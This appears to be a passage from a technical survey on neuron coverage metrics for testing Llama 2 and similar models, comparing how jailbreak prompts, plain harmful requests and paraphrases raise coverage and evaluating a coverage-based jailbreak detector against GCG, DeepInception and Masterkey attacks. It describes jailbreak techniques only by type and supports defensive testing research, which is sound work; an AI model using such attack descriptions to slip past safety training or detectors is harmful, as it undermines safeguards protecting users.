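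To keep the score from falling, Yuan and colleagues ignore any input that would lower it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, they raise the score to 25, and 10 and −10 then raise it to 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, the score rises to 100 and stays there. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues reply that coverage of a neural network isn't comparable to coverage of code and that developers should make NLC as large as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can still guide a tool that generates tests.

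The table applies the criteria to prompts A, B and C. For KMNC, NBC and SNAC, it uses an assumed training-data range of 0 to 0.5 for every neuron.

| Criterion | A | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| NC, threshold 0.15 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| KMNC, 2 sections | 3/8 | 4/8 | 6/8 |
| NBC | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| SNAC | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
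| TKNC, k = 2 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| TKNP, k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| TKNP, k = 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| TFC, distance 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| TFC, distance 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NLC | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.031 |

At a threshold of 0.25, B adds nothing to NC, which seems right for a paraphrase. At 0.15, B raises NC, and the three prompts together cover the whole layer. TKNC, TKNP and TFC are just as sensitive to their settings, and none of the definitions includes a rule for choosing them. The threshold also has a large effect on real models. When Ren and colleagues ran the same sets of texts through Llama 2, NC was 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% at 0.5 and 37.1% at 0.75.

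### Why the replies cannot determine coverage

Coverage cannot be calculated from a model's replies alone, because two models that always give the same replies can have different activations. A small change to Llama 2 is enough to produce such a pair.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a feed-forward layer receives a vector x of 4,096 numbers, expands it into 11,008 intermediate activations, and compresses these back into 4,096 numbers. Intermediate activation j is

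a_j = s(g_j · x) × (u_j · x),

where g_j and u_j are rows of two weight matrices, the gate projection and the up-projection, and s is a fixed function. The layer's output is

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₁₁₀₀₈d₁₁₀₀₈,

where d_j is column j of a third matrix, the down-projection.

Now double the row u_j and halve the column d_j. The intermediate activation becomes

s(g_j · x) × (2u_j · x) = 2a_j,

and its contribution to the output is

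2a_j × (d_j / 2) = a_j d_j,

exactly as before. The layer's output is therefore the same for every possible x, and so are all the later hidden states and the probability of every token. Rounding doesn't give the change away either, because computers store these numbers in binary and can double or halve them exactly, except at the extremes of their range.

This edit does change coverage. Suppose the four neurons in the example are intermediate activations, and someone edits the second one this way. Prompt B now gives it an activation of 0.4 instead of 0.2, which crosses the threshold of 0.25. Over the three prompts, NC now goes from 1/4 to 2/4 to 4/4, where before it went from 1/4 to 1/4 to 3/4. The two models have different coverage but identical replies and token probabilities, so a tester can't calculate coverage from those outputs and has to read the activations.

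The same argument shows that a fixed threshold is partly arbitrary. Instead of 2, the factor could be 1,000, which would push many more activations over the threshold, or 1/1,000, which would drop most of them below it. A negative factor would reverse their signs. By choosing a factor for each neuron, someone could raise or lower the NC of these units almost at will without changing any of the model's replies. So a score of 60% doesn't mean that the suite has tested 60% of what the model can do. Two test suites are still comparable if they run on the same downloaded weights, because the activations are on the same scale for both. Comparing scores between models is riskier, though less so for Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which started from the same base weights.

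Pei and colleagues put some layers on a common scale by calculating

(out − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest activations in the layer for that input. This doesn't solve the problem, because the edit changes one neuron relative to its neighbours. For prompt B, the scaled activation of the second neuron would still rise from 0.25 to 0.75. TKNC, TFC and NLC also depend on the relative scale of the neurons. KMNC, NBC and SNAC do not, as long as the tester measures the ranges on the edited model, because low_n and high_n double along with the activation.

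Some studies count only the outputs of whole layers, which this edit leaves unchanged. Those outputs do change if the sign of one hidden-state coordinate is reversed everywhere: in the token vectors, in every weight that adds to the coordinate and in every weight that reads from it. Llama's norm step only rescales the numbers, so the reversals cancel out and the replies stay the same. But a neuron's activation of 0.6 becomes −0.6, and NC no longer counts it.

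A tester can avoid the need for hidden states by measuring coverage on the scores that a network gives its possible answers. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from these scores, or from the layer just before them. But coverage of the scores alone can't distinguish two inputs that produce the same scores through different computations inside the model.

Most coverage criteria that need activations don't need the model's weights. Yuan and colleagues call these criteria grey-box and contrast them with neuron path coverage, which uses weights and gradients to trace the neurons that contributed most to an answer. The distinction makes little practical difference with an open-weight model, because a tester gets the activations by downloading the weights and running the model.

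### From hundreds of neurons to hundreds of thousands

The digit-reading network had 268 neurons. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied coverage criteria to four language models, including Llama-2-7b-chat. They count the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 blocks, each with two layers that output 4,096 numbers, which makes

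32 × 2 × 4,096 = 262,144 neurons.

That is about twice as many as Pei and colleagues' 15 networks have in total. Ren and colleagues also count the intermediate activations and the combined results of the attention heads before their final projection, which gives the same model 745,472 neurons.

Even at this size, NC needs only about 33 kilobytes, because it stores one yes-or-no entry for each of 262,144 neurons. KMNC with 1,000 sections needs about 33 megabytes, plus space for each neuron's range. NLC stores a number for every pair of neurons in a layer. For Llama-2-7b-chat, that comes to about 1.07 billion numbers, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Updating these numbers for one new prompt takes about 2,000 times as many operations as comparing every activation with a threshold.

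The time it takes to calculate coverage also depends on how the software is written. Yuan and colleagues found that most existing tools handled neurons one at a time, and that tests guided by these tools spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

Some coverage criteria take too much computation to measure, no matter how good the software is. Path coverage counts routes through consecutive layers, with one neuron from each. Three layers of 4,096 neurons have about 69 billion routes, and every added layer multiplies the number by 4,096. Ren and colleagues left out path coverage and a criterion that counts combinations of neurons within a layer, because the computation needed for both grows exponentially.

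Researchers need a lot of storage if they keep the activations, for example to compare several criteria on the same data. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 queries, or about 650 megabytes per query. The layer outputs of Llama-2-7b-chat for one token take up half a megabyte at two bytes per number, so they presumably stored hidden states for many tokens per query. A tester who wants only an NC score can discard the activations after each prompt and keep the yes-or-no entries.

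### Criteria that need the training data

KMNC, NBC and SNAC need each neuron's lowest and highest activation over the training data. Nobody outside Meta can calculate these ranges for Llama 2, because Meta never published the data. Even with the data, calculating them would be impractical, because the model would have to process 2 trillion tokens again. That would take about a third as much computation as the original training, since training a model on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running it. Zhou and colleagues left out all three criteria because finding the ranges would take too long.

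Zhou and colleagues left out surprise coverage for a similar reason. It measures how far the activations for a test input lie from those for the training inputs, and some versions compare each new input with every training input. The hidden states for 8,000 queries, equivalent to 0.0002% of the training data, filled 5.2 terabytes. At that rate, the hidden states for all the training data would fill about 2.6 million terabytes. NLC can use training data for a starting estimate of how activations vary, but it doesn't need any, so the researchers kept it and calculated it from the test suites alone.

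Ren and colleagues ran KMNC, NBC and SNAC on Llama 2. They fine-tuned the model for particular tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, and appear to have taken the ranges from the training set for each task. This is feasible because the sets contain at most a few million examples, but it changes what the scores mean. Ranges taken from news articles describe how neurons behave on news, so a harmless question about cooking might push many neurons outside their ranges and raise NBC just because the question isn't news.

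Such substitute ranges are the only ones available for Llama 2. KMNC, NBC and SNAC need these ranges, but the doubling edit doesn't affect them because they measure each neuron on its own scale. The criteria that work without training data mostly depend on a scale that is partly arbitrary. The table shows what the two teams did with each criterion.

| Criterion | Needed besides the suite's activations | Tester chooses | Zhou and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
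|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | nothing | threshold | used | used |
| KMNC | ranges from training data | number of sections | left out | used |
| NBC, SNAC | ranges from training data | width of range, optionally | left out | used |
| TKNC, TKNP | nothing | k | used | left out |
| TFC | nothing | distance | used | not considered |
| NLC | nothing | nothing | used | used |
| Surprise coverage | activations from training data | number of levels of surprise | left out | left out |
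| Causal coverage | tests of which neurons affect which | number of layers | left out | used on three layers |

Only NC and NLC appear in both studies. Ren and colleagues dropped TKNC and TKNP because ranking neurons and storing patterns takes more computing resources than most of the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues dropped causal coverage because it took hundreds of times as long as NC, while Ren and colleagues made it practical by looking at only three layers. So two papers' "coverage" figures for Llama 2 may not measure the same thing.

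### Which neurons, and at which token?

Even papers that use NC can differ in what they count. Zhou and colleagues calculate it separately for attention and feed-forward layers. At the same threshold, Llama-2-7b-chat had an NC of 0.51 for the attention layers and 0.77 for the feed-forward layers on 1,500 ordinary prompts. Ren and colleagues include the intermediate activations but exclude the queries, keys and values, which an attention layer uses to calculate how much each token should draw on the others. They regard these as steps in a calculation rather than separate units. Some newer criteria, including RACC, count safety directions instead of neurons. Harmful prompts vary along these directions.

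The threshold has to suit what is being measured. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.25 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.1 for OPT-125M, a much smaller model, and 50 for Gemma-2-27B. For TFC they used distances from 5 to 1,000. They chose the thresholds by trial and say that their experiments are about trends, not exact values. Even within Llama-2-7b-chat, one threshold doesn't suit every block. They recorded the largest activation of each neuron and found that these values tend to grow from the early blocks to the late ones. A threshold that is hard to reach in an early block may therefore be easy to reach in a late one, where a neuron can count as covered even if its activation isn't unusual for that block.

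A language model also produces new activations for every token, while the formulas assume one activation per neuron for each input. Zhou and colleagues use the activations at the last token of the prompt, the only token that can reflect the whole prompt. The reply, including any refusal, begins right after it. They repeated the measurement at each of the next ten tokens, but in the larger models this made jailbreak prompts harder to distinguish from paraphrased ordinary prompts.

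Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the input. They argue that averaging reduces noise and resembles the way testers of image networks combine activations from different parts of a picture. Averaging also works for models in which tokens can draw on later ones, where the last token has no special role. They cut off most inputs at 128 tokens.

Averaging can hide a brief, strong activation. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and one neuron's activation is 5 at one token and 0 at the rest. Its average is 0.05, so at a threshold of 0.25 the neuron counts as uncovered. Under the last-token rule, it counts as covered only if that one token is the last. A tester could instead count a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds the threshold at any token, but then long prompts would score higher just because they contain more tokens. Many jailbreak prompts place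 a short harmful request inside a long story, so the choice of rule can determine whether the request affects the score.

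## Does higher coverage on Llama 2 mean that more failures have been found?

Higher coverage on Llama 2 usually means that a test suite contains more kinds of prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the suite has found more failures, meaning harmful replies to requests that Meta trained the model to refuse. Two studies that measured coverage on Llama 2 seem to disagree. Zhou and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts raise coverage far more than paraphrases do, and they treat high coverage as a sign that a prompt is likely to expose a fault. Ren and colleagues found almost the same coverage for inputs that caused errors as for similar inputs that did not.

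### Adding jailbreak prompts to an ordinary test suite

Zhou and colleagues ran the same prompts through OPT-125M, Llama-2-7b-chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. They measured coverage on 1,500 ordinary instructions, then added 500 prompts of one kind and measured it again. In one version, the added prompts paraphrased instructions already in the suite, such as "Name the capital city of France" for "What is the capital of France?". In another, they were harmful requests in plain words, which a safety-trained model should refuse. In the last, they were jailbreak prompts, which put harmful requests into templates designed to get around a refusal.

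The researchers think a good criterion should rise very little for paraphrases and a lot for jailbreak prompts. NC did this in Llama 2's attention layers. It started at 0.51 and rose by 3.20% with the paraphrases, 10.37% with the plain harmful requests and 18.87% with the jailbreak prompts. These percentages are relative to the starting score, so the jailbreak prompts raised NC to about 0.61. The attention layers have 131,072 neurons, so the jailbreak prompts covered about 12,600 new ones and the paraphrases about 2,100.

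NC can't fall when a tester adds prompts, so part of any rise may come from the larger number of prompts. To check this, the team also replaced 500 of the ordinary instructions, keeping the suite at 1,500 prompts. Replacing them with paraphrases lowered NC by 4.89%, while replacing them with jailbreak prompts still raised it by 14.46%.

The other criteria gave mixed results on Llama 2. The table shows how much coverage rose under each one, in percent, when the team added 500 prompts.

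| Criterion | Layers | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | attention | 3.20 | 10.37 | 18.87 |
| NC | feed-forward | 0.67 | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| TKNC | attention | 8.10 | 14.95 | 19.74 |
| TKNC | feed-forward | 7.20 | 18.90 | 28.29 |
| TKNP | attention | 33.00 | 24.67 | 33.27 |
| TKNP | feed-forward | 21.20 | 52.53 | 90.62 |
| TFC | attention | 24.90 | 23.16 | 25.33 |
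| TFC | feed-forward | 17.79 | 52.40 | 67.48 |
| NLC | attention | 2.03 | 0.99 | 5.07 |
| NLC | feed-forward | 0.54 | 1.40 | 3.62 |

In the attention layers, TKNP counted nearly every prompt as new. The 1,500 ordinary instructions produced 1,500 different patterns, and the 500 paraphrases added another 495. TFC in those layers also rose about as much for paraphrases as for jailbreak prompts. NLC varied greatly from model to model. Jailbreak prompts raised it by 5.07% in Llama 2's attention layers and by 108.73% in OPT's. The researchers concluded that NC and TKNC were the most dependable because they responded weakly to paraphrases, strongly to jailbreak prompts, and fairly consistently across the four models.

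Even NC depends on where the tester measures it. In Llama 2's feed-forward layers, it rose by 2.85% for plain harmful requests and 2.84% for jailbreak prompts, so a tester who looked only at those layers would see almost no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

The TKNP results also point to a probable flaw in the experiment. The 500 plain harmful requests added exactly 370 patterns in the attention layers of both OPT and Llama 2, two very different models. Since almost every paraphrase added a pattern, the most likely explanation is that about 130 of the 500 requests were exact repeats of others. If so, the team compared about 370 distinct harmful requests with 500 jailbreak prompts, which would exaggerate the gap between 10.37% and 18.87%.

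### Which blocks and tokens respond

To compare parts of a model, Zhou and colleagues calculated how much more coverage rose for jailbreak prompts than for paraphrases:

relative coverage growth = max((C_jailbreak − C_paraphrase) / C_ordinary, 0).

Here C_ordinary is the coverage of the original 1,500 prompts, and the other two are the coverage after adding 500 prompts. For NC on Llama 2, the value was 15.67% in the attention layers and 2.16% in the feed-forward layers. For TKNC, it was 11.65% in the attention layers and 21.09% in the feed-forward layers. On the other three models, the value was higher in the attention layers under both criteria.

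With NC, the difference was largest in blocks 5 to 21 of Llama 2's 32 blocks. A tester short of computing time could measure only those blocks, but would have to find the right range for each new model. In Pythia, which has 36 blocks, the range was 23 to 33. TKNC varied less with depth, and the early blocks were slightly better than the late ones.

Before measuring coverage, the team ran a smaller experiment on Llama 2's hidden states. They took 200 prompts of each kind and used an algorithm to group similar vectors without information about which prompts produced them. Ordinary instructions and their paraphrases stayed in one group throughout the model. Plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts shared a group in block 4 but had separated by block 31. The jailbreak prompts in this experiment were harmful requests followed by a string of machine-generated text, so the separation may reflect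 the difference between refusing and complying, or only the presence of the string.

In the three larger models, jailbreak prompts stood out most at the last token of the prompt and less as the reply went on. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models write more varied replies, which makes the suites look more alike. The hidden states at the last prompt token determine how the reply begins, so they could contain signs of a coming failure. But since the score distinguishes jailbreak prompts best before the reply starts, it may mainly reflect the prompt.

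### Using coverage to recognise jailbreak prompts

Coverage would be useful for safety even without finding failures if it could be used to detect attacks reliably. Zhou and colleagues built a detector that counts the active neurons in each block's attention layer. For Llama 2, this gives 32 numbers per prompt, which a small neural network uses to classify the prompt as ordinary or as a jailbreak attempt. They trained the network on 2,500 ordinary instructions and 2,500 jailbreak prompts from JailBreakV, leaving out prompts with machine-generated suffixes.

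They then tested it on new prompts from the same two sources and on four sets they had not used in training. One of these, TruthfulQA, contains ordinary questions, and the other three contain jailbreak prompts. GCG attacks use machine-generated suffixes. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method classified correctly on Llama 2. Where the team tried two versions of a method, the table shows the one with the higher average.

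| Method | Ordinary instructions | TruthfulQA | JailBreakV | GCG | DeepInception | Masterkey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron counts | 95.6 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 86.0 | 100 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Grouping hidden states | 62.8 | 0 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.8 |
| Self-reminder | – | – | 60.5 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 73.6 |
| PARDEN | 54.7 | 34.5 | 61.9 | 89.5 | 98.0 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| Perplexity filter | 98.7 | 97.6 | 9.4 | 81.5 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 |

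The perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught most GCG suffixes, which look like nonsense, but missed every DeepInception and Masterkey prompt because they are written in fluent sentences. Self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly, and PARDEN relies on the model's own judgment. The method that grouped hidden states caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged every TruthfulQA question as an attack.

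The neuron counts did better than all of these, averaging 93.92%. They had an advantage on JailBreakV because the network had been trained on other prompts from that collection, but they also worked on types of attack it had not been trained on. False alarms would be a problem in everyday use. The detector flagged 4.4% of ordinary instructions, so if one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak attempt, it would raise about 44 false alarms for each attempt it caught.

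The team also used coverage to sort tests, classifying a prompt as redundant if it raised coverage by less than a single paraphrase did on average. On Llama 2, this correctly classified 83.4% of the paraphrases as redundant and 97.8% of the jailbreak prompts as worth keeping, for an average of 90.6%. In a small trial, their only experiment that counted successful attacks, they found more working jailbreak prompts when coverage guided the search.

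The labels used to test both the detector and the sorting method describe the type of prompt. A jailbreak prompt counted as a jailbreak even if Llama 2 would have refused it. The detector's 93.92% accuracy is therefore for recognising jailbreak attempts, and it doesn't show whether the detector can pick out the ones that work. The tests also didn't include harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so they don't show whether the detector was responding to the template or to the harmful request inside it.

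### Coverage rises even without safety training to defeat

OPT-125M and Pythia-12B have no safety training, so jailbreak prompts have no trained refusals to defeat. If coverage rose on Llama 2 because jailbreak prompts defeated its safety training, it should rise much less on these two models. The table shows the rise in NC, in percent, in the attention layers of all four models.

| Model | Safety training | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
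|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | no | 1.94 | 3.60 | 7.94 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | yes | 3.20 | 10.37 | 18.87 |
| Pythia-12B | no | 4.78 | 7.54 | 24.07 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | yes | 2.70 | 3.40 | 10.05 |

Jailbreak prompts raised NC most on Pythia, where they raised it more than three times as much as plain harmful requests did, although Pythia isn't trained to refuse either. The gap between the two was 16.5 percentage points on Pythia and 8.5 on Llama 2. The team used a different activation threshold for each model, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. But safety training can't explain the gap on Pythia, and whatever does probably contributes to the gap on Llama 2.

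Zhou and colleagues noticed this and suggest that language models may use particular neurons for particular subjects, so harmful content could activate neurons that ordinary instructions don't. This could explain why harmful requests of any kind raise coverage, but not why jailbreak prompts raise it further, since both concern harmful subjects. The researchers suggest that the further increase comes from the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreak prompts, and from the more varied output these prompts may produce.

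Prompt length may affect coverage too, since a template can turn a one-line request into a long story or a list of rules. A long, harmless story that ends in an instruction might also activate many neurons that short questions do not.

The results for plain harmful requests further weaken the link between coverage and failures. Llama 2 should refuse these requests, yet they raised NC by 10.37%, more than half the rise from jailbreak prompts. A tester who saw only the coverage score couldn't tell whether it rose because the model failed or because it refused a new kind of request. Reading the replies would show which had happened, but the team didn't report how many of the 500 jailbreak prompts in the coverage experiment succeeded.

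### Separating errors from novelty

To find out whether errors raise coverage, a researcher needs two sets of inputs that are equally new to the suite, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong. Ren and colleagues built such sets for Llama 2, BERT, T5 and other language models. The paper labels its results "Llama-2", although its list of models describes the original LLaMA. The 7-billion-parameter versions of both models have the same number of neurons.

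Each fine-tuned model had a task, such as classifying the sentiment of a text or whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them. Changed texts that the model still classified correctly went into a noise set, and those that changed its answer went into an error set. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a pair of questions didn't affect the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it label two different questions as having the same meaning. For translation and summarisation, the researchers used attacks that made the output worse.

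On Llama 2, one set of errors raised NBC from 0.450 to 0.675 and NC at a threshold of 0.75 from 0.371 to 0.417. The noise set raised coverage by nearly as much, so adding only the error set would have given the impression that coverage detects errors. The next table gives the average results for decoder models, the group that includes Llama 2, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point. NLC+ is the version of NLC that skips inputs that would lower the score.

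| Criterion | Rise from noise | Rise from errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.002 | – |
| NC, threshold 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| NBC | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.020 |
| SNAC | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.019 |
| NLC | −0.019 | −0.013 | 0.248 |
| NLC+ | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.823 |
| Causal coverage | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

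The paper's abstract reports that errors added 0.32% coverage across all criteria and types of model. The body of the paper gives 0.28%, and averaging the published table gives about 0.23 percentage points. The totals behind the 0.28% don't match the table, so the figures may come from different versions of the analysis. All three figures put the extra coverage at about a quarter to a third of a percentage point, and noise alone produced about 95% of the total rise in the table.

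The difference was larger than average in decoder models. Their extra coverage from errors was about 0.5 points, and at a threshold of 0.75, errors raised NC by more than twice as much as noise. So NC may contain some information about errors in Llama 2 if the tester chooses a high enough threshold. However, an attack may have to change more of a text to flip the answer, so some of the extra coverage could come from the larger changes rather than the error.

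At low thresholds the comparison can't show much, because coverage is already close to its maximum. Before the researchers added any errors, NC on Llama 2 was 0.966 at a threshold of 0.25, which left only 3.4% of neurons for new inputs to cover. On BERT, NC was already 1.000, so no new input could raise it. Such cases lower the average difference between errors and noise, but they don't show that errors have no effect.

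To help distinguish small effects from chance, the team drew five subsamples for each setting and used a paired t-test to check whether errors raised coverage consistently more than noise did. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large if errors and noise had the same effect. Across all types of model, 16 of the 26 settings that could be tested had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce only one or two. Neither version of NLC had a p-value below 0.05 in any of these settings.

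So errors probably raise several criteria slightly more than noise does. But this is little help to a tester with a single NBC score, since an error set raised it by 0.221 and a noise set by 0.216. A few extra harmless typos could cancel the difference. In the published figures for T5, noise raised NBC more than errors did, yet the test for the opposite effect gave a p-value of 0.064. The averages and the p-values may therefore come from different runs.

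Coverage was somewhat more useful as a guide for finding errors. Ren and colleagues made random changes to texts and checked how many of 10,000 new inputs caused a classification error. Without guidance, 1,589 did. When the search kept inputs that raised NC and changed them further, 1,604 did, a difference small enough to be chance. Using NBC instead led to 1,815 errors, SNAC to 1,801, and all three criteria together to 2,045. The combined criteria therefore beat the unguided search by 4.56 percentage points, which matches the paper's abstract but not the 3.35% in its introduction.

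This is consistent with the tiny difference between errors and noise. A search can use a weak signal many times, keeping the changes that affect the model and dropping the ones that don't. Over thousands of attempts, a slight tendency toward errors can produce more of them, even if you can't tell from a single coverage score whether an input caused one.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

If coverage mostly responds to new inputs, it should at least distinguish a varied test suite from a repetitive one. Ren and colleagues tested this by building two repetitive suites from a small part of their original texts and slightly altered copies of those texts. One was the same size as the original suite and the other was larger. The original suite should score highest, followed by the larger repetitive suite and then the smaller one.

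On Llama 2, NC at a threshold of 0.75 gave 0.371, 0.313 and 0.284, which is the expected order. The original suite scored higher than a larger suite of near-copies, so the number of texts mattered less than their variety. The order was right in 26 of 33 combinations of model, criterion and setting for the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. That makes 44 of 55, though the paper prints 44 of 56. Most of the wrong orderings came from the two versions of NLC and from NC at low thresholds, where saturation left little room for differences.

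The researchers also tested whether coverage reflects the balance of categories in a suite. They compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. NBC on Llama 2 rose from 0.313 to 0.327 when they doubled the number of texts, and to 0.450 when half came from another category. Coverage followed this expected order in 30 of 33 cases.

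Kim and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind the first of these tests, which Ren's team borrowed from earlier work on images by Yuan and colleagues. They argue that a suite's diversity depends on how one measures it. Two pictures that look the same to a person can produce very different activations, so a suite of near-copies may be diverse when measured by activations. They picked 100 images at random, made noisy copies of them, and found that the resulting activations had nearly the same distribution as those of the full test set. When all 100 images came from one cluster of similar images, the difference was about 200 times larger.

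The objection weakens the exact figure of 26 out of 33, because some of the expected orders may be wrong. It matters less for the category test, in which the researchers added texts with different labels. Neither test used prompts from different areas of safety, such as weapons and fraud, so coverage might distinguish sports news from business news and still miss a gap in a safety test suite.

Kim and colleagues also question whether inputs that leave the answer unchanged are just noise. They made 101 faulty versions of an image classifier and tested them with different sets of images. Ordinary test images revealed 44 of the faults, and a set of images with small changes that did not alter the original network's answers revealed 46. Such images may be close to the point where the network's answer would change, and so may reveal a fault in a later version. Similarly, some texts in Ren's noise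 set may be useful tests even though Llama 2 answered them correctly. Higher coverage could then mean that a test suite is better, even if it has not yet found more failures.

### The earlier dispute over image models

Researchers debated this question about image models long before they measured coverage on Llama 2. In 2017, Pei and colleagues presented NC as a good measure of how comprehensive a test is. *DeepTest* (2017) reported that NC varied with the images and steering angles of self-driving systems, and proposed using it to estimate how diverse tests were. A year later, Ma and colleagues found that coverage tended to rise when they added adversarial images, which have small changes designed to cause a wrong answer. This seemed to connect coverage with failures.

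Critics argued that the errors were found because of the adversarial search, not high coverage. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), adversarial images exist almost everywhere in the space that coverage criteria divide into small regions. A search designed to find errors will therefore find them in many regions, whether or not high coverage is useful.

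In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether testing and retraining for high coverage makes a network more resistant to attack. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each separately on three kinds of adversarial images, for 100 models in all. They compared eight coverage criteria with measures of robustness and found little correlation. Because they studied the quality of the network, their result doesn't directly show how well coverage measures the quality of a test suite.

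In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added the goal of activating more neurons to two attack methods and produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. Out of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the rate of successful attacks, only 2 were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Raising neuron coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

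Part of the reason may be that the modified attacks had two goals. As the researchers gave more weight to activating neurons, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. This is good evidence against maximising NC to find errors. It is weaker evidence against using NC to check a finished test suite for gaps, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say explicitly that they don't consider NC useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) examined a related finding, that tests guided by coverage uncover fewer defects than tests guided by gradients.

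*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found an even clearer conflict between coverage and errors, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation between one coverage criterion and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. Five other criteria showed no moderate or strong positive correlation either.

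On Llama 2, by contrast, replacing ordinary instructions with jailbreak prompts raised NC by 14.46%. The results probably differ because adversarial images look almost identical to ordinary ones, while jailbreak prompts look very different from ordinary instructions. Both results make sense if coverage measures variety.

Counting each failure as a separate fault can also be misleading. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that many wrong answers can have the same cause, so it groups errors by probable cause and counts the groups. Jailbreak prompts built from templates raise the same problem. If one template works with 100 different requests, the tester has 100 harmful replies but may have found only one weakness in the safety training.

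### Why both studies of Llama 2 can be right

Coverage rose sharply when Zhou and colleagues switched to jailbreak prompts, which were new to a suite of ordinary instructions. Ren and colleagues kept the kind of input nearly the same and changed whether the model made an error. Their noise and error sets were about equally new, and coverage barely moved. Both results are what one would expect if coverage mainly tracks novelty.

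The two studies also measured different failures. A classifier that misreads a typo may go through almost the same internal steps as one that reads it correctly. But a chat model does something quite different when it complies with a harmful request than when it refuses, and this could change its activations more. Ren's models had been fine-tuned for tasks such as classification and translation, which don't involve refusing, so the results can't rule out that successful jailbreaks raise coverage on Llama 2 more than failed ones do.

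Kim and colleagues use an example from ordinary software to explain why higher coverage doesn't always mean more failures have been found. One test that crashes a program may run only a small part of the code, while a large suite may run nearly all of it without finding a fault. Similarly, someone testing Llama 2 might have one suite of 500 near-identical jailbreak prompts that all work, and another of 500 prompts on many subjects that the model correctly refuses. The first suite would contain more failures, but the second could easily have higher coverage.

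A tester can still use coverage to find gaps. If 500 new prompts add almost nothing to NC, and the score wasn't already close to its maximum, the new prompts probably resemble ones already in the suite. If they add a lot, they probably differ from the existing prompts in some way, and may be more likely to expose weaknesses that earlier tests missed. The tester has to read the replies to know whether they did.

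Two comparisons would show more directly whether coverage on Llama 2 responds to jailbreaks themselves. The first would put harmless and harmful requests into the same templates. If NC rose equally for both, the template would be the likely cause. One of Wei and colleagues' design principles is that harmless prompts should not raise a safety coverage score. The second would compare jailbreak prompts that worked with ones that Llama 2 refused, using the same template and similar lengths. A higher score for the successful prompts would be much better evidence that coverage tracks failures than a difference between jailbreak prompts and ordinary instructions.

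## Can coverage count safety concepts instead of neurons?

Coverage can count directions in a model's hidden states instead of neurons. A score built this way is largely insensitive to harmless prompts, unlike neuron-level criteria. The best-developed version for safety testing is RACC, which Wei and colleagues tested on Vicuna-7b-v1.5, Llama-2-7b-chat and Alibaba's newer Qwen-2.5-7B. It is less certain that each direction represents a safety concept, or that RACC can distinguish successful jailbreak prompts from other harmful prompts.

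RACC measures each prompt along 64 "safety directions", along which harmful prompts differ from one another. It responds to a weakness of NC and similar criteria, which treat every neuron alike. Most of what neurons respond to is unrelated to safety, so under those criteria a batch of recipes can raise coverage as much as a batch of requests for weapons.

### How RACC finds its directions

The tester first chooses a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly across the kinds of harm being tested. SORRY-Bench has 44 topics, so each gets two or three prompts. The tester runs the model on these prompts and records the hidden states after blocks 15 to 18 of 32, because earlier studies found that the middle blocks of a model represent meaning well. The tester then follows the remaining steps separately for each of the four blocks and averages the four results to get the final score.

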